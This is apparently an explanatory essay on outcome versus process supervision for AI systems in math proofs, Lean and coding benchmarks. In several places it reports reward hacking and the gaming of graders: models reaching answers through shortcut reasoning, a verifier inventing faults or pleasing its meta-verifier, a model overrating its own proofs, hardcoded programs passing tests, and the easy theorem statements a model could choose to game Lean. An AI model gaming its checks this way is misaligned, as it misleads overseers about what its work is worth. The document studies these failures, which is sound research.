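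This solution fails only if the task description requires a particular method for finding the primes. It passes the final-answer check, and it would also pass a judgment of the whole solution if the judge asked only whether the reasoning was valid. The task description also determines which numbers count as correct. Ren and colleagues accepted numerical answers within 5% of the reference, and by that rule 14.5 would pass as the numerator of the fraction.

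They also tested three strong models with a prompt that discouraged shortcuts and let them say when they couldn't solve a problem rigorously. As the prompt became stricter, the share of hacked solutions fell from 22.3% to 6.9%, and the share of right answers fell from 41.5% to 33.3%. The share of answers that were right without hacking fell much less, from 34.7% to 31.3%. The models mostly gave up on problems they had been hacking, and declined to answer 22.5% of the time. On competition mathematics, where the models could more often find honest solutions, one version of the prompt raised the share of right answers without hacking from 51.9% to 56.2%.

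Other researchers ask for both an answer and its justification. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) told models to write full solutions to 382 competition problems with known answers. A solution passes only if its answer matches the key and a second check finds that every step follows from the problem, an earlier step or a standard fact. The answer key easily rules out many bad solutions, so the weaker judge that checks the steps has fewer chances to make mistakes. On 200 solutions, this procedure reached 93.5% accuracy, measured against a stronger model's verdicts after people had settled the disagreements.

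Judging the reasoning is much less reliable than checking the answer against a key. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) found that a single general-purpose model agreed poorly with people about which solutions to a set of inequality problems were sound. A panel of five specialised judges, one for the answer and four for different kinds of mistake in the steps, came close to the human labels, and the answer judge agreed with people almost perfectly. Model judges also tend to be more lenient than people. In one case from *QEDBENCH* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a university-level proof 0.9 out of 1 and praised its structure, although the proof omitted a necessary assumption.

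## What is the outcome when the task asks for a written proof?

A proof task has no answer key because the question states the conclusion. In the first problem of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), competitors had to prove that for any positive integers k and d there is a number N such that, for every odd n greater than N, every digit of n^k in base 2n is greater than d. Every attempt ends with the claim that such an N exists, so a checker who looked only at last lines would pass them all. The same was true of the fraction problem once the task became "prove that the number is 14".

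A checker can still give the whole proof a single verdict, like an outcome label. But she has to read the steps to reach that verdict, which sounds like process supervision.

### A verifier in place of an answer key

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. They rejected the usual reward for correct final answers because it also rewards solutions that reach the right answer through bad reasoning, and because many theorems have no final answer to check. They add that models trained on final answers are bad at checking proofs and often accept ones with obvious flaws.

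They replaced the answer key with a trained verifier, a model that reads a problem and a proof, lists any faults and gives a score. A complete and rigorous proof scores 1, a sound proof with minor errors or missing details scores 0.5, and a fatally flawed proof scores 0. Mathematicians scored a sample of proofs on the same scale, and the verifier's reward was 1 minus the gap between its score and theirs.

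The verifier's own task therefore does have an answer key, the expert's score. The verifier's reward didn't depend on whether the faults it listed were real, so this is plainly outcome supervision. It also has the usual weakness, because a verifier can give a flawed proof the right score while listing faults that the proof doesn't contain.

To close this gap, Shao and colleagues added meta-verification. Another model, trained on experts' ratings of verifier analyses, rated whether the listed faults existed and justified the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by this rating, so a right score with invented faults could earn nothing. The average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores became no more accurate. The meta-verifier both supplied the reward and measured the gain, so part of the rise may come from the verifier learning to write analyses that the meta-verifier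 rates highly. Meta-verification judges the verifier's reasons, which is process supervision, but it too gives one number for the whole analysis.

### Rewarding a model for checking its own proof

Shao and colleagues then used the verifier to train the model that writes the proofs. They instructed the verifier to explain whether each key step was accurate before giving its score. The proof-writing model received only the score.

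They noticed that this model tended to call its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws in them. So they made it follow each proof with an assessment of that proof, including a score, and rewarded both parts:

R = 0.76 s + 0.24 (1 − |s′ − s|) m

Here, s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the model's score for its own proof, and m is the meta-verification rating of the self-assessment. The table gives the reward when the format is right and m is 1, its highest value.

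| Verifier's score for the proof | Model's score for its own proof | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A model earns a small reward for a hopeless proof if it admits the proof is hopeless, and nothing if it claims the proof is sound. Shao and colleagues expected this to encourage the model to find and fix faults before finishing. That aim concerns how the model works, but the reward depends only on the finished text. The reward also measures honesty by the model's agreement with the verifier, so if both overlook the same error, the model earns the full 1.00.

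As the proofs improved, their errors became subtler and experts took longer to label them. Shao and colleagues reasoned that checking a reported fault is easier than finding one, so they automated the labelling. The verifier analysed each new proof many times, and meta-verification decided which reports of faults were valid. If enough valid reports supported the lowest score, the proof received that score. If there were no valid reports, it received 1, which meant only that repeated reading had found nothing wrong. The researchers discarded unclear cases or passed them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely.

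For competition problems, the finished model kept a pool of candidate proofs, checked each one 64 times and rewrote the best, stopping when a proof passed all 64 checks or after 16 rounds. Experts marked the highest-scoring proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO, a gold-medal result. On the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human competitor scored 90.

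People graded these proofs, so the results are good evidence that the model learned more than how to satisfy its verifier. The model also beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 of DeepSeek's own problems, but this is weaker evidence because only DeepSeek's verifier scored the results.

### How graders look for errors

One wrong step can invalidate a proof, so a reader who finds a real flaw should outweigh any number who find none. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to grading in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*. A model reads the proof several times, and the proof fails if the model finds a flaw in any reading.

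This can beat a majority vote. Suppose, for illustration, that eight independent readings each have a 30% chance of catching a certain flaw. The probability that at least one catches it is 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 94%, but the probability that a majority of five or more catch it is only about 6%. However, more sound proofs also fail. If each reading has a 2% chance of wrongly rejecting a sound proof, the probability that at least one of the eight rejects it is about 15%.

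Huang and colleagues found that majority voting barely helped, while the pessimistic rule kept improving as they added readings. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, also accepted a proof only if all eight readings accepted it. This raised the share of flawed proofs that their verifier rejected from 77.0% to 85.0%, but lowered the share of sound proofs it accepted from 81.4% to 79.4%. The gain is much smaller than in the invented example, presumably because a model tends to miss the same flaws each time it reads a proof.

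In the best version of Huang and colleagues' method, the model reads the whole proof, then concentrates on each half, then on each quarter, and stops once it finds a flaw. They tested it with GPT-5-mini on IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 proofs that experts had marked out of 7. It rejected 81.6% of the flawed proofs and accepted 85.0% of the sound ones, while a single reading rejected roughly 66% and accepted 91.7%. Each round examines smaller pieces, as a person labelling steps would, but the method still gives the whole proof one pass or fail. It is hard to say in which round outcome supervision would become process supervision.

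Checking a proof more closely can also produce wrong verdicts. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) found that a prompt demanding strict step-by-step checking made models reject many correct proofs. They suggest that the models missed how a proof's overall structure can resolve an apparent problem with a single step. In a case from *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), an AI system called one step flawed but later withdrew the verdict because its supposed refutation didn't address the exact statement.

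Kong and colleagues give a related reason to distrust first-error labels. Model-written proofs often contain a small slip, such as a notation mistake, well before the error that ruins the argument. The annotators therefore read to the end and mark recoverable errors separately from the first fatal one. A first-error label works well for the fraction problem, where the first error is also the serious one, but in a long proof it may mark a minor slip instead of the fatal error.

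Graders can also fail in the opposite direction, by repairing the proof as they read. Naik and colleagues describe a model that supplied a missing justification and then passed the proof. They made use of this tendency by telling the model to repair the proof and to fail it if the repair was more than trivial. *FaithSieve* (2026) describes a similar problem in formal checking, where a strong theorem-proving program may prove the claim directly and miss an error in the written argument. In both cases the grader checks whether the theorem can be proved instead of whether the written argument proves it.

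### How often graders agree with experts

Naik and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of sound proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected. Guessing would score 50%, and the six models they tested scored between 76.6% and 87.7%.

Grading a proof is easier with a correct proof to compare it against. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, gave one to each model acting as a judge, and the best cheap models agreed with experts about as often as much more expensive ones. On IMO-GradingBench, when a proof passed only if three cheap models all passed it, the verdicts matched the experts' pass or fail 87.9% of the time, though failing every proof would have matched 65.9%. Experts had still failed about one in seven of the proofs that all three models passed.

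Kong and colleagues also checked whether the models' reasons matched the experts'. Their 888 proofs came mostly from undergraduate and doctoral mathematics. The selection favoured proofs on which an earlier model had given inconsistent verdicts, so the figures probably understate performance on ordinary proofs.

| Model | Sound proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Flawed proofs rejected for matching reasons |
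|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest reasoning setting) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

About a quarter of GPT-5.5's correct rejections had reasons that didn't match, like a right answer with wrong working. Kong and colleagues also trained two verifiers, one only on whether its verdict was right and the other on its reasons as well. The verifier trained on reasons rejected 72.1% of flawed proofs, and the one trained only on verdicts rejected 67.3%. The test had only 94 proofs, so the difference is a handful at most, but it is in the same direction as the advantage of step labels in answer tasks.

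Experts can miss errors when they read proofs. Huang and colleagues reviewed 20 cases in which GPT-5 had rejected a proof that experts had marked correct. They judged that the model had found a critical error the experts had overlooked in nine cases, and a minor one in nine more. Of 20 such rejections by a much weaker model, 18 were nonsense. Huang and colleagues had an interest in the result, since it favours their method, but agreement with experts probably does understate how well the strongest models grade.

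### Partial credit and rubrics

Many graders give a mark out of 7 instead of a pass or fail, which allows credit for an unfinished proof. Converting the mark to a pass or fail requires a threshold. Naik and colleagues counted only 7 as correct in their main results, while Grayzel also passed 6, so a proof marked 6 could fail in one study and pass in the other. The task description has to specify how imperfect an acceptable proof can be.

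A rubric sets out in advance what earns marks. In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 3 Pro to write a rubric for each of about 5,000 olympiad-style problems. They then trained a small model on the marks another model gave using these rubrics. Under one rubric, a proof earns 1 point for an inequality, 4 for showing that a sequence is bounded and 2 for showing that it is periodic. The rubric also lists claims that earn nothing and a condition that caps the mark at 5.

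Qu and colleagues call this "outcome-reward RL" and say they use no process rewards. But they also describe the feedback as dense, because it credits partial progress, not only complete success. Both descriptions are fair, since the judge checks for intermediate results and the model in training receives the total score.

How much the total reveals about the intermediate results depends on how the points are divided and awarded. If the judge awards each of the three parts in full or not at all, and no cap applies, a total of 5 can only mean credit for the inequality and boundedness. If the parts were worth 2, 2 and 3 instead, a total of 5 could come from either of two combinations. Part marks would make totals ambiguous under the original rubric too, since 2 points could mean periodicity or half the credit for boundedness.

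A valid proof that takes a different route may also reach none of the results in a rubric. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) therefore groups reference solutions by approach, writes a rubric for each group and marks each proof by the rubric for the approach it follows. *QEDBENCH* told its 48 expert graders to give full credit to any logically complete proof, whatever its route. A rubric that credits only the expected route supervises the method more tightly than the task requires.

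Finer marks are harder to agree on. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted errors in correct solutions to the six USAMO 2025 problems, producing 48 solutions. Two experts gave the same mark out of 7 for 58% of them and came within one point for 85%. The experts' agreement was 0.76 on a scale where 0 is chance, 1 is perfect and larger disagreements count more heavily. In the main comparison, no model reached 0.70 even with a reference solution and marking scheme, and none exceeded 0.53 without them. The exact figures are uncertain with so few solutions, but the gap between grading with and without a marking scheme is large.

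Averaging seems more useful for marks than for pass-or-fail verdicts, where it does little. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* compared model marks with human marks on 90 proofs. The correlation was 0.56 for one reading by a small model, 0.73 for the mean of five readings, and above 0.8 when the average also included marks from two other models. A mark can be too high or too low, so errors in opposite directions can cancel.

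### Does "outcome" or "process" describe a proof grade better?

The argument for calling a proof's grade an outcome is that the model in training receives one number after it has finished, and a low number doesn't show which step to change. Researchers who train on machine-checked proofs use the word this way. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026), for example, calls a verdict on the whole proof outcome-based and verdicts on individual commands process-based. The single number can also be based on verdicts about each step. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), one step judged wrong is enough to fail the whole proof.

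Some faults also don't belong to any written step. In *Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction*, Zou, Wei and colleagues (2026) check solutions to tasks that ask for an answer against a list of claims. The solver never wrote some of these claims, such as the claim that the solution has found every root of x² = 4. A grader who judged only the written lines would miss omissions such as a missing root.

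The argument for calling proof grading "process" is based on how the grader reaches the grade. People trust a proof because someone has followed each step, which is how Ought thought people could trust work that has no result to check. For anyone deciding whether to rely on the grade, this matters more than its being a single number. But because the grade depends on a reader's judgment, a proof can pass with steps that only look right, especially if the grader is lenient. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted well over half of the flawed proofs in Kong and colleagues' test.

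## If a computer checks every line of a proof, what can step labels add?

Lean accepts a proof only if every inference in it is valid, so step labels can't reveal a mistake in a proof that Lean has accepted. They might still help with the proofs that Lean rejects, and a model learning to prove hard theorems writes many of those.

### How Lean accepts a proof

To prove something in Lean, a person first writes a formal statement, which becomes the goal. She then writes commands called tactics, each of which closes the goal or replaces it with simpler ones. Lean runs a tactic by matching it against the definitions and theorems in its library and expanding it into detailed formal inferences, a process called elaboration. If elaboration fails, Lean records an error at that tactic.

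Lean accepts the proof only if no tactic has an error and no goal remains open. A small program at Lean's core, the kernel, must also check the fully expanded proof against the original statement, so a bug in a tactic shouldn't let a false theorem through. People can also run other checkers on the same proof. The Lean website's 2026 news includes the launch of Lean Kernel Arena, a public benchmark of independent proof checkers.

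Here is the fraction problem in Lean, starting from line 3 of the trace:

```lean
import Mathlib

theorem numerator (x : ℚ) (h : 5 * x = 2 * (3 * x - 7)) : x = 14 := by
  have h4 : 5 * x = 6 * x - 14 := by linarith
  have h5 : 5 * x - 6 * x = -14 := by linarith
  have h6 : -x = -14 := by linarith
  linarith
```

The top line loads Mathlib, a large library of mathematics for Lean. The theorem statement runs from `theorem` through `x = 14`. It declares that x is a rational number, gives the name h to the assumption that 5x = 2(3x − 7), and claims that x = 14. Each `have` states one line of the trace, and `linarith`, a tactic for linear equations and inequalities, derives it from what came before. The last `linarith` proves that x = 14.

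If the writer loses the minus sign in h5, `linarith` fails there and Lean rejects the proof. The next two lines produce no errors, even if the writer carries the slip into h6, because Lean continues after a failed `have` as though the claim were true. −x = 14 does follow from 5x − 6x = 14, and the conclusion x = 14 still follows from h. So Lean marks only line 5. None of the three ways of checking the lines described earlier gives the same result, although all of them also place the first error at line 5.

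If the writer instead leaves out the last line, Lean rejects the proof even though every remaining line is valid, because the goal x = 14 is still unproved.

### A verdict on every tactic

Since Lean records errors tactic by tactic, it supplies both an outcome label and step labels without human annotators. Minsu Kim and Se-Young Yun trained models on both in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*. They started from STP-Lean and DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, two 7-billion-parameter language models that could already write Lean proofs. For each of the 10,000 theorems in the training set, the model wrote four complete proofs, and Lean had 15 seconds to check each one.

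The outcome reward was 1 for an accepted proof and 0 for a rejected one. Each tactic also received a score of its own:

- If Lean accepted the proof, every tactic scored 1.
- If Lean rejected it, tactics before the first error scored −0.05.
- The tactic with the first error, and every tactic after it, scored −0.1.

If each line of the faulty numerator proof counts as one tactic, h4 would score −0.05 and the other three lines −0.1, including the two where Lean found no error. Kim and Yun's reason is that a model writes each tactic as a continuation of everything before it, so whatever follows the first error builds on an invalid start.

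They then subtracted from each tactic's score the share of the four proofs that Lean accepted. A failure therefore receives a larger penalty on a theorem that the model usually proves. The table shows the resulting scores.

| Proofs accepted, out of four | Tactic in an accepted proof | Tactic before the first error | Tactic from the first error on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | −0.05 | −0.10 |
| 1 | 0.75 | −0.30 | −0.35 |
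| 2 | 0.50 | −0.55 | −0.60 |
| 3 | 0.25 | −0.80 | −0.85 |
| 4 | 0 | none | none |

Every tactic in an accepted proof gets the same score, which can be calculated from the four outcome labels alone. The step labels for these proofs therefore only repeat the outcome. For a rejected proof, they add one fact, the position of the first error. That position changes a tactic's score by only 0.05, and if any of the four proofs succeeds, a sound tactic in a failed attempt loses nearly as much as the tactic that failed.

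The extra fact matters most when Lean rejects all four proofs. The outcome reward depends on how each proof compares with the others, so it gives the model nothing to learn from when all four fail. The tactic scores still penalize the failing tactics twice as hard as the sound ones before them.

### Did the tactic scores help?

Kim and Yun tested the models on MiniF2F, a set of competition-style problems, and ProofNet, a set of undergraduate-level theorems. A model had 64 attempts at each theorem and succeeded if Lean accepted any of them. The table gives the share of theorems proved, with the standard deviation.

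| Training | STP-Lean, MiniF2F | STP-Lean, ProofNet | DeepSeek-Prover, MiniF2F | DeepSeek-Prover, ProofNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 56.7% ± 0.2 | 19.1% ± 0.4 | 57.2% ± 0.2 | 17.7% ± 0 |
| Outcome reward only | 57.9% ± 0.5 | 19.0% ± 0.3 | 57.4% ± 0.4 | 17.6% ± 0.8 |
| Tactic scores only | 56.8% ± 0.6 | 17.9% ± 0.8 | 57.8% ± 1 | 17.6% ± 0.3 |
| Both | 59.2% ± 0.5 | 19.0% ± 0.3 | 57.8% ± 0.4 | 18.5% ± 0.3 |

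On MiniF2F, the outcome reward alone raised STP-Lean's score by 1.2 points, and adding the tactic scores raised it by another 1.3. Neither helped STP-Lean on ProofNet. For DeepSeek-Prover, adding the tactic scores to the outcome reward gained 0.4 points on MiniF2F and 0.9 on ProofNet.

These differences are small. The MiniF2F test set has 244 problems, so 1.3 points is about three theorems. The figures come from the final version of each trained model, so the standard deviations probably reflect repeated attempts by that version. Retraining with different random seeds could make the results vary more.

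Kim and Yun also ran a version that helps separate the information in the step labels from their other effects. They set both penalties to −0.1, so every tactic in a rejected proof got the same score and the labels no longer showed where the proof went wrong. With 64 attempts, STP-Lean still proved 58.7% (± 0.8) of MiniF2F, 0.8 points more than with the outcome reward alone and half a point less than with the full method. With 32 attempts, this version did slightly better than the full method, at 57.7% against 57.1%. On ProofNet, it did about a point worse than the full method at both budgets.

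So on MiniF2F, much of the gain doesn't seem to come from knowing which step was wrong. One possible source is where the score was applied. Kim and Yun added each tactic's score only to its first token, which usually belongs to the tactic's name, so training put extra weight on the choice of tactic. STP-Lean proved 57.8% of MiniF2F when they spread the same scores over all the tactic's tokens and 57.5% when they put the score on the last token, and neither result beats the outcome reward alone.

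Removing the rule that carries the first error forward to later tactics lowered scores by about a point on MiniF2F and 0.7 points on ProofNet. Kim and Yun treat this as evidence for the rule. They may be right, but the drop is no larger than other effects here that could be due to chance.

The "tactic scores only" row doesn't test pure process supervision either, because the tactic scores already include the outcome. The scoring rule gives every tactic a 1 when Lean accepts the whole proof.

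Another limit is that Lean checks only whether a tactic is valid. One problem from the 2019 IMO asks for every function f from integers to integers for which f(2a) + 2f(b) = f(f(a + b)) for all a and b. The trained model substituted nine particular pairs of numbers into the equation, simplified the results, and called `omega`, a tactic for linear arithmetic on integers. `omega` failed because it couldn't handle the unknown function. Only the failing tactic and those after it received the larger penalty, although the mistake was the plan itself. Lightman and colleagues' annotators could have marked the nine substitutions neutral, since they were correct but made no progress.

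### How big is a step?

The numerator theorem doesn't need four lines. `linarith` can prove it in one:

```lean
theorem numerator_short (x : ℚ) (h : 5 * x = 2 * (3 * x - 7)) : x = 14 := by
  linarith
```

Under Kim and Yun's rule, this proof's only tactic scores 1 if Lean accepts the proof and −0.1 if Lean rejects it. The step label is now the same as the outcome label, because there are no other tactics to distinguish this one from. The task and the theorem haven't changed; the writer has only used a program to do the algebra.

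Part of the process happens inside the tactic. `linarith` searches for a way to combine the assumptions that proves the goal, and Lean expands what it finds into a series of formal inferences. A researcher with enough time could label those inferences instead of the line that calls `linarith`. But labels on parts of a proof would add information only when `linarith` fails, and then it produces no finished proof to label.

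Steps can grow in other ways. A one-line tactic can cite a library theorem whose proof may take many pages. A writer can also combine ten manual tactics into a new one and call it once. A count of correct steps is therefore a poor measure of how much reasoning a proof contains, unless everyone has agreed on which tactics are permitted. A task description could list them.

A proof can also have more steps than it needs. Kim and Yun print a failed attempt by STP-Lean, from before they trained it, that ends with nine copies of `assumption`, a tactic that closes a goal if one of the assumptions already states it. The tactic before them is meant to close the last goal, so the nine copies are unnecessary, but in an accepted proof each would still have scored 1. Rewarding each tactic might teach a model to pad its proofs, though Kim and Yun found that average proof length stayed stable during training.

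### Two proofs of one theorem

Lean treats the four-line and the one-line proof of the numerator theorem as equal. It does this for any two proofs of the same statement, a rule that logicians call proof irrelevance, and a very short theorem expresses it:

```lean
theorem same_proof (p : Prop) (a b : p) : a = b := rfl
```

Here p is any statement, and a and b are any two proofs of it. The proof, `rfl`, works only when Lean can verify that both sides of an equation are the same.

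So no later theorem can depend on how somebody proved an earlier one. A mathematician who uses the numerator theorem can rely on x being 14, but nothing she builds on it can depend on whether the proof took four lines or one. If two outcomes of a proof task count as different only when Lean can distinguish them, then all accepted proofs of a statement have the same outcome. This result is stronger than that of the earlier rewriting, in which the outcome could include the whole trace and two different traces always counted as two outcomes.

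Proof irrelevance doesn't apply to failed attempts, because an attempt that Lean rejects isn't a proof. It therefore gives no reason to treat an attempt that fails at h5 as equal to one that fails at the last line. Failed attempts are also where Kim and Yun's step labels differ from the outcome label.

People who use Lean often care which proof they have. Kim and Yun counted a valid proof as a failure if Lean took more than 15 seconds to check it, so one valid proof could earn the full reward and another nothing. Training with this limit gave better overall results than training with a 30-second limit, and they suggest that the shorter limit favoured concise proofs. Mathematicians also read proofs to learn why a theorem is true, and they can learn little from a single `linarith`.

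### What Lean can't check

Lean checks the proof against the formal statement, but somebody has to decide what that statement should be. In the numerator example, the first three lines of the trace turned a sentence about a fraction into the equation 5x = 2(3x − 7). The formal proof leaves out those lines and starts with the equation as its assumption h, and Lean doesn't check where an assumption came from. A person who labelled the three lines would therefore add a check that Lean doesn't make, which is whether the equation follows from the original sentence.

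Small choices in a statement can change its meaning. A numerator is a whole number, so a writer might reasonably declare x to be a natural number (ℕ) instead of a rational number. In Lean, natural-number subtraction stops at zero, so 0 − 7 is 0. Then x = 0 satisfies 5x = 2(3x − 7) because both sides are 0, and the claim that x must be 14 is false.

That mistake would at least become apparent when every attempt to prove the theorem failed. The opposite mistake is harder to notice. Suppose the writer mistypes the assumption as 5x = 5x − 14, which no number satisfies. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so Lean would accept a proof that x is 14 and also a proof that x is 15.

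A reader also has to look for gaps that Lean permits. A writer can put `sorry` in place of any missing part of a proof, and Lean will continue with a warning. She can also add new axioms, and a false axiom can make any statement provable. Both are quick to check because Lean can list the axioms a theorem depends on, including `sorry`, but it has no command to check whether a definition means what its name suggests.

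Outcome supervision by Lean is very hard to game when the statement is fixed. Kim and Yun, for example, gave their models finished statements and asked only for the proofs. Gaming is much easier when the model also writes the statement, because a model rewarded for producing accepted theorems of its own choosing could do well by stating easy ones.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI published ten results by an internal model in a 249-page document. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), each came with a formal Lean proof that a machine could check again. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI took responsibility for the proofs' correctness.

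On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. They came from an evaluation in which it gave the model about 4,000 problems. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most results took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing. Only some had Lean proofs. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), from late November, reports that about 42% of the main results had a formal proof. This time OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data and warned that some of the unformalised results could be wrong.

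Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew one manuscript because a sign error had invalidated its argument, along with two others that used the same construction. The error is the same type as the one at line 5 of the fraction problem, and a line-by-line Lean version of the argument would have failed at that step. OpenAI also revised fourteen more manuscripts. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the changes included repaired proofs, corrected claims and clearer hypotheses.

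Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-checked manuscripts first. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he worried about the manuscripts Lean had not checked, which made up most of the collection. The previous section's points about human and model graders still apply to those manuscripts, and a label locating the first serious error would save readers a lot of work.

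Even formalised results need human readers. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant, only one of which had a Lean proof. Lean could settle whether that theorem holds, but Buzzard judged by reading whether it was worth having. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* likewise notes that independent mathematicians still have to assess the assumptions and significance of a formally verified result.

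A separate OpenAI result shows that a Lean proof can differ from the argument in the manuscript released with it. On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, and released a paper and a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the paper's argument. Hansen still thinks the Lean code contains a solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

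The Lean code may prove the theorem by a different argument from the paper's. Lean would treat the two proofs as equal, provided that both prove the same statement. If Lean accepts the code, the theorem is true, but this gives no assurance about any line of the paper's proof, which is the one people read. Anyone who wants to know whether the paper's own argument works needs step labels for the paper, however thoroughly Lean has checked the code.

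A dispute over another announcement concerns whether OpenAI proved the right statement. On 26 October OpenAI claimed to have proved the existence of pure Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, and described this as part of a Millennium Prize problem. A committee of five physicists at first kept the 1,147-page argument private and later released the Lean code. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a blog post by a critic of the announcement, argues that the code proves only a weak form of existence, which the official description of the prize problem rules out unless the solver also proves further properties. The post is polemical, but a specialist can check this claim by comparing the formal statement with the official description.

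The physicists' committee also published assessments of the material. In a later post, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, the same critic observes that the assessments of the pure Yang–Mills part mainly check whether the Lean code agrees with the ordinary-language claims. Without that check, a reader has no reason to connect the code with the claims, but the two can agree and still address an easier problem than the prize problem.

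## Is a program the process or the outcome?

A program is a text that describes steps for a computer to carry out. A checker can treat it as an outcome, by running it and looking only at the output, or read it line by line, as a grader reads a proof. Lean can check a proof completely once someone has supplied the right statement, but most programming tasks come with only a few tests or a paragraph of English. What counts as the outcome depends on whether the task is to pass those tests, to meet a specification (a precise statement of what the program must do) or to deliver a change that the software's maintainers will accept.

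### One formula and three programs

The fraction problem becomes a programming task when letters replace its numbers. The denominator is now d less than k times the numerator x, and the fraction is equivalent to p/q, so x/(kx − d) = p/q. Cross-multiplying gives qx = pkx − pd. Collecting the x terms gives x(pk − q) = pd, so x = pd/(pk − q). With the original numbers, k = 3, d = 7, p = 2 and q = 5, the formula gives 14/1, or 14.

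Here are three attempts at the program in Python:

```python
def constant(k, d, p, q):
    return 14

def product(k, d, p, q):
    return p * d

def formula(k, d, p, q):
    return p * d / (p * k - q)
```

The table shows what each returns for four sets of inputs.

| k, d, p, q | Correct answer | `constant` | `product` | `formula` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 7, 2, 5 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| 4, 6, 1, 3 | 6 | 14 | 6 | 6 |
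| 5, 8, 1, 3 | 4 | 14 | 8 | 4 |
| 3, 7, 1, 3 | None exists | 14 | 7 | Division by zero |

If the task is to pass a test suite that contains only the top row, all three programs succeed. If the suite also includes the next row, `constant` fails but `product` passes, because pk − q is 1 in both rows and dividing by 1 changes nothing. Adding the row with k = 5 makes `product` fail too. However many rows the suite has, somebody could write a program that passes by storing the listed answers and returning 14 for everything else.

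A specification covers every input. Suppose one requires a program to return an x for which x/(kx − d) = p/q, for any positive whole numbers k, d, p and q. `constant` and `product` violate it, even if nobody thinks of an input that exposes them. `formula` violates it too, because it fails when pk = q, but so would any other program, since the equation then has no solution. The writer of the specification has to decide what should happen when pk = q. If she adds the condition that pk ≠ q, `formula` is correct, and whoever calls it must avoid those inputs. If she requires a "no solution" message instead, `formula` is wrong.

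A maintainer can object to things that neither the tests nor the specification mention. Suppose the function is part of a website that sets school exercises. For k = 4, d = 6, p = 2 and q = 3, `formula` returns 2.4, which satisfies the equation but is a strange numerator to show a child. The maintainer might reject the change for that reason, or because the website already has a function that does the same job. She might also overlook the case pk = q, which somebody writing a specification would have had to consider.

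The outcome depends on how the task is described. If the task is to pass the tests, the outcome is a few returned values, and the code is only the process that produces them. If the task is to meet the specification, the outcome is the program's behaviour on all inputs. For the maintainer, the outcome includes the text of the program, so reading the code line by line is part of judging it.

### When tests reject correct programs

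`constant` passes a test it should fail. Tests can also fail programs that do what the task asked. The best-documented cases come from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from the history of open-source Python projects. Each problem starts from an issue, a report of a bug or missing feature, and its tests come from the pull request, or proposed change, that resolved the issue. The model gets the issue and the code but not the tests. It succeeds if its change makes the failing tests pass without breaking any that already passed. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 of these problems that engineers screened for unfair tests.

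That screening missed many faulty problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in the tests or description of 82 problems (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests required specific implementation details. In 18.8%, they checked for functions that the description didn't mention, and another 5.1% had other faults.

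One problem asked for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name the issue never mentioned, so a correct solution that used any other name failed. In another, the original pull request had fixed three bugs in a function for modular roots, and the tests covered all three even though the description covered only one.

The 59.4% applies only to the audited problems, all of which a model often failed. The 82 faulty problems are about 16% of the full 500, and the unaudited problems may include more. Auditing only frequent failures is also a poor way to find tests that are too lenient, since a model tends to pass those.

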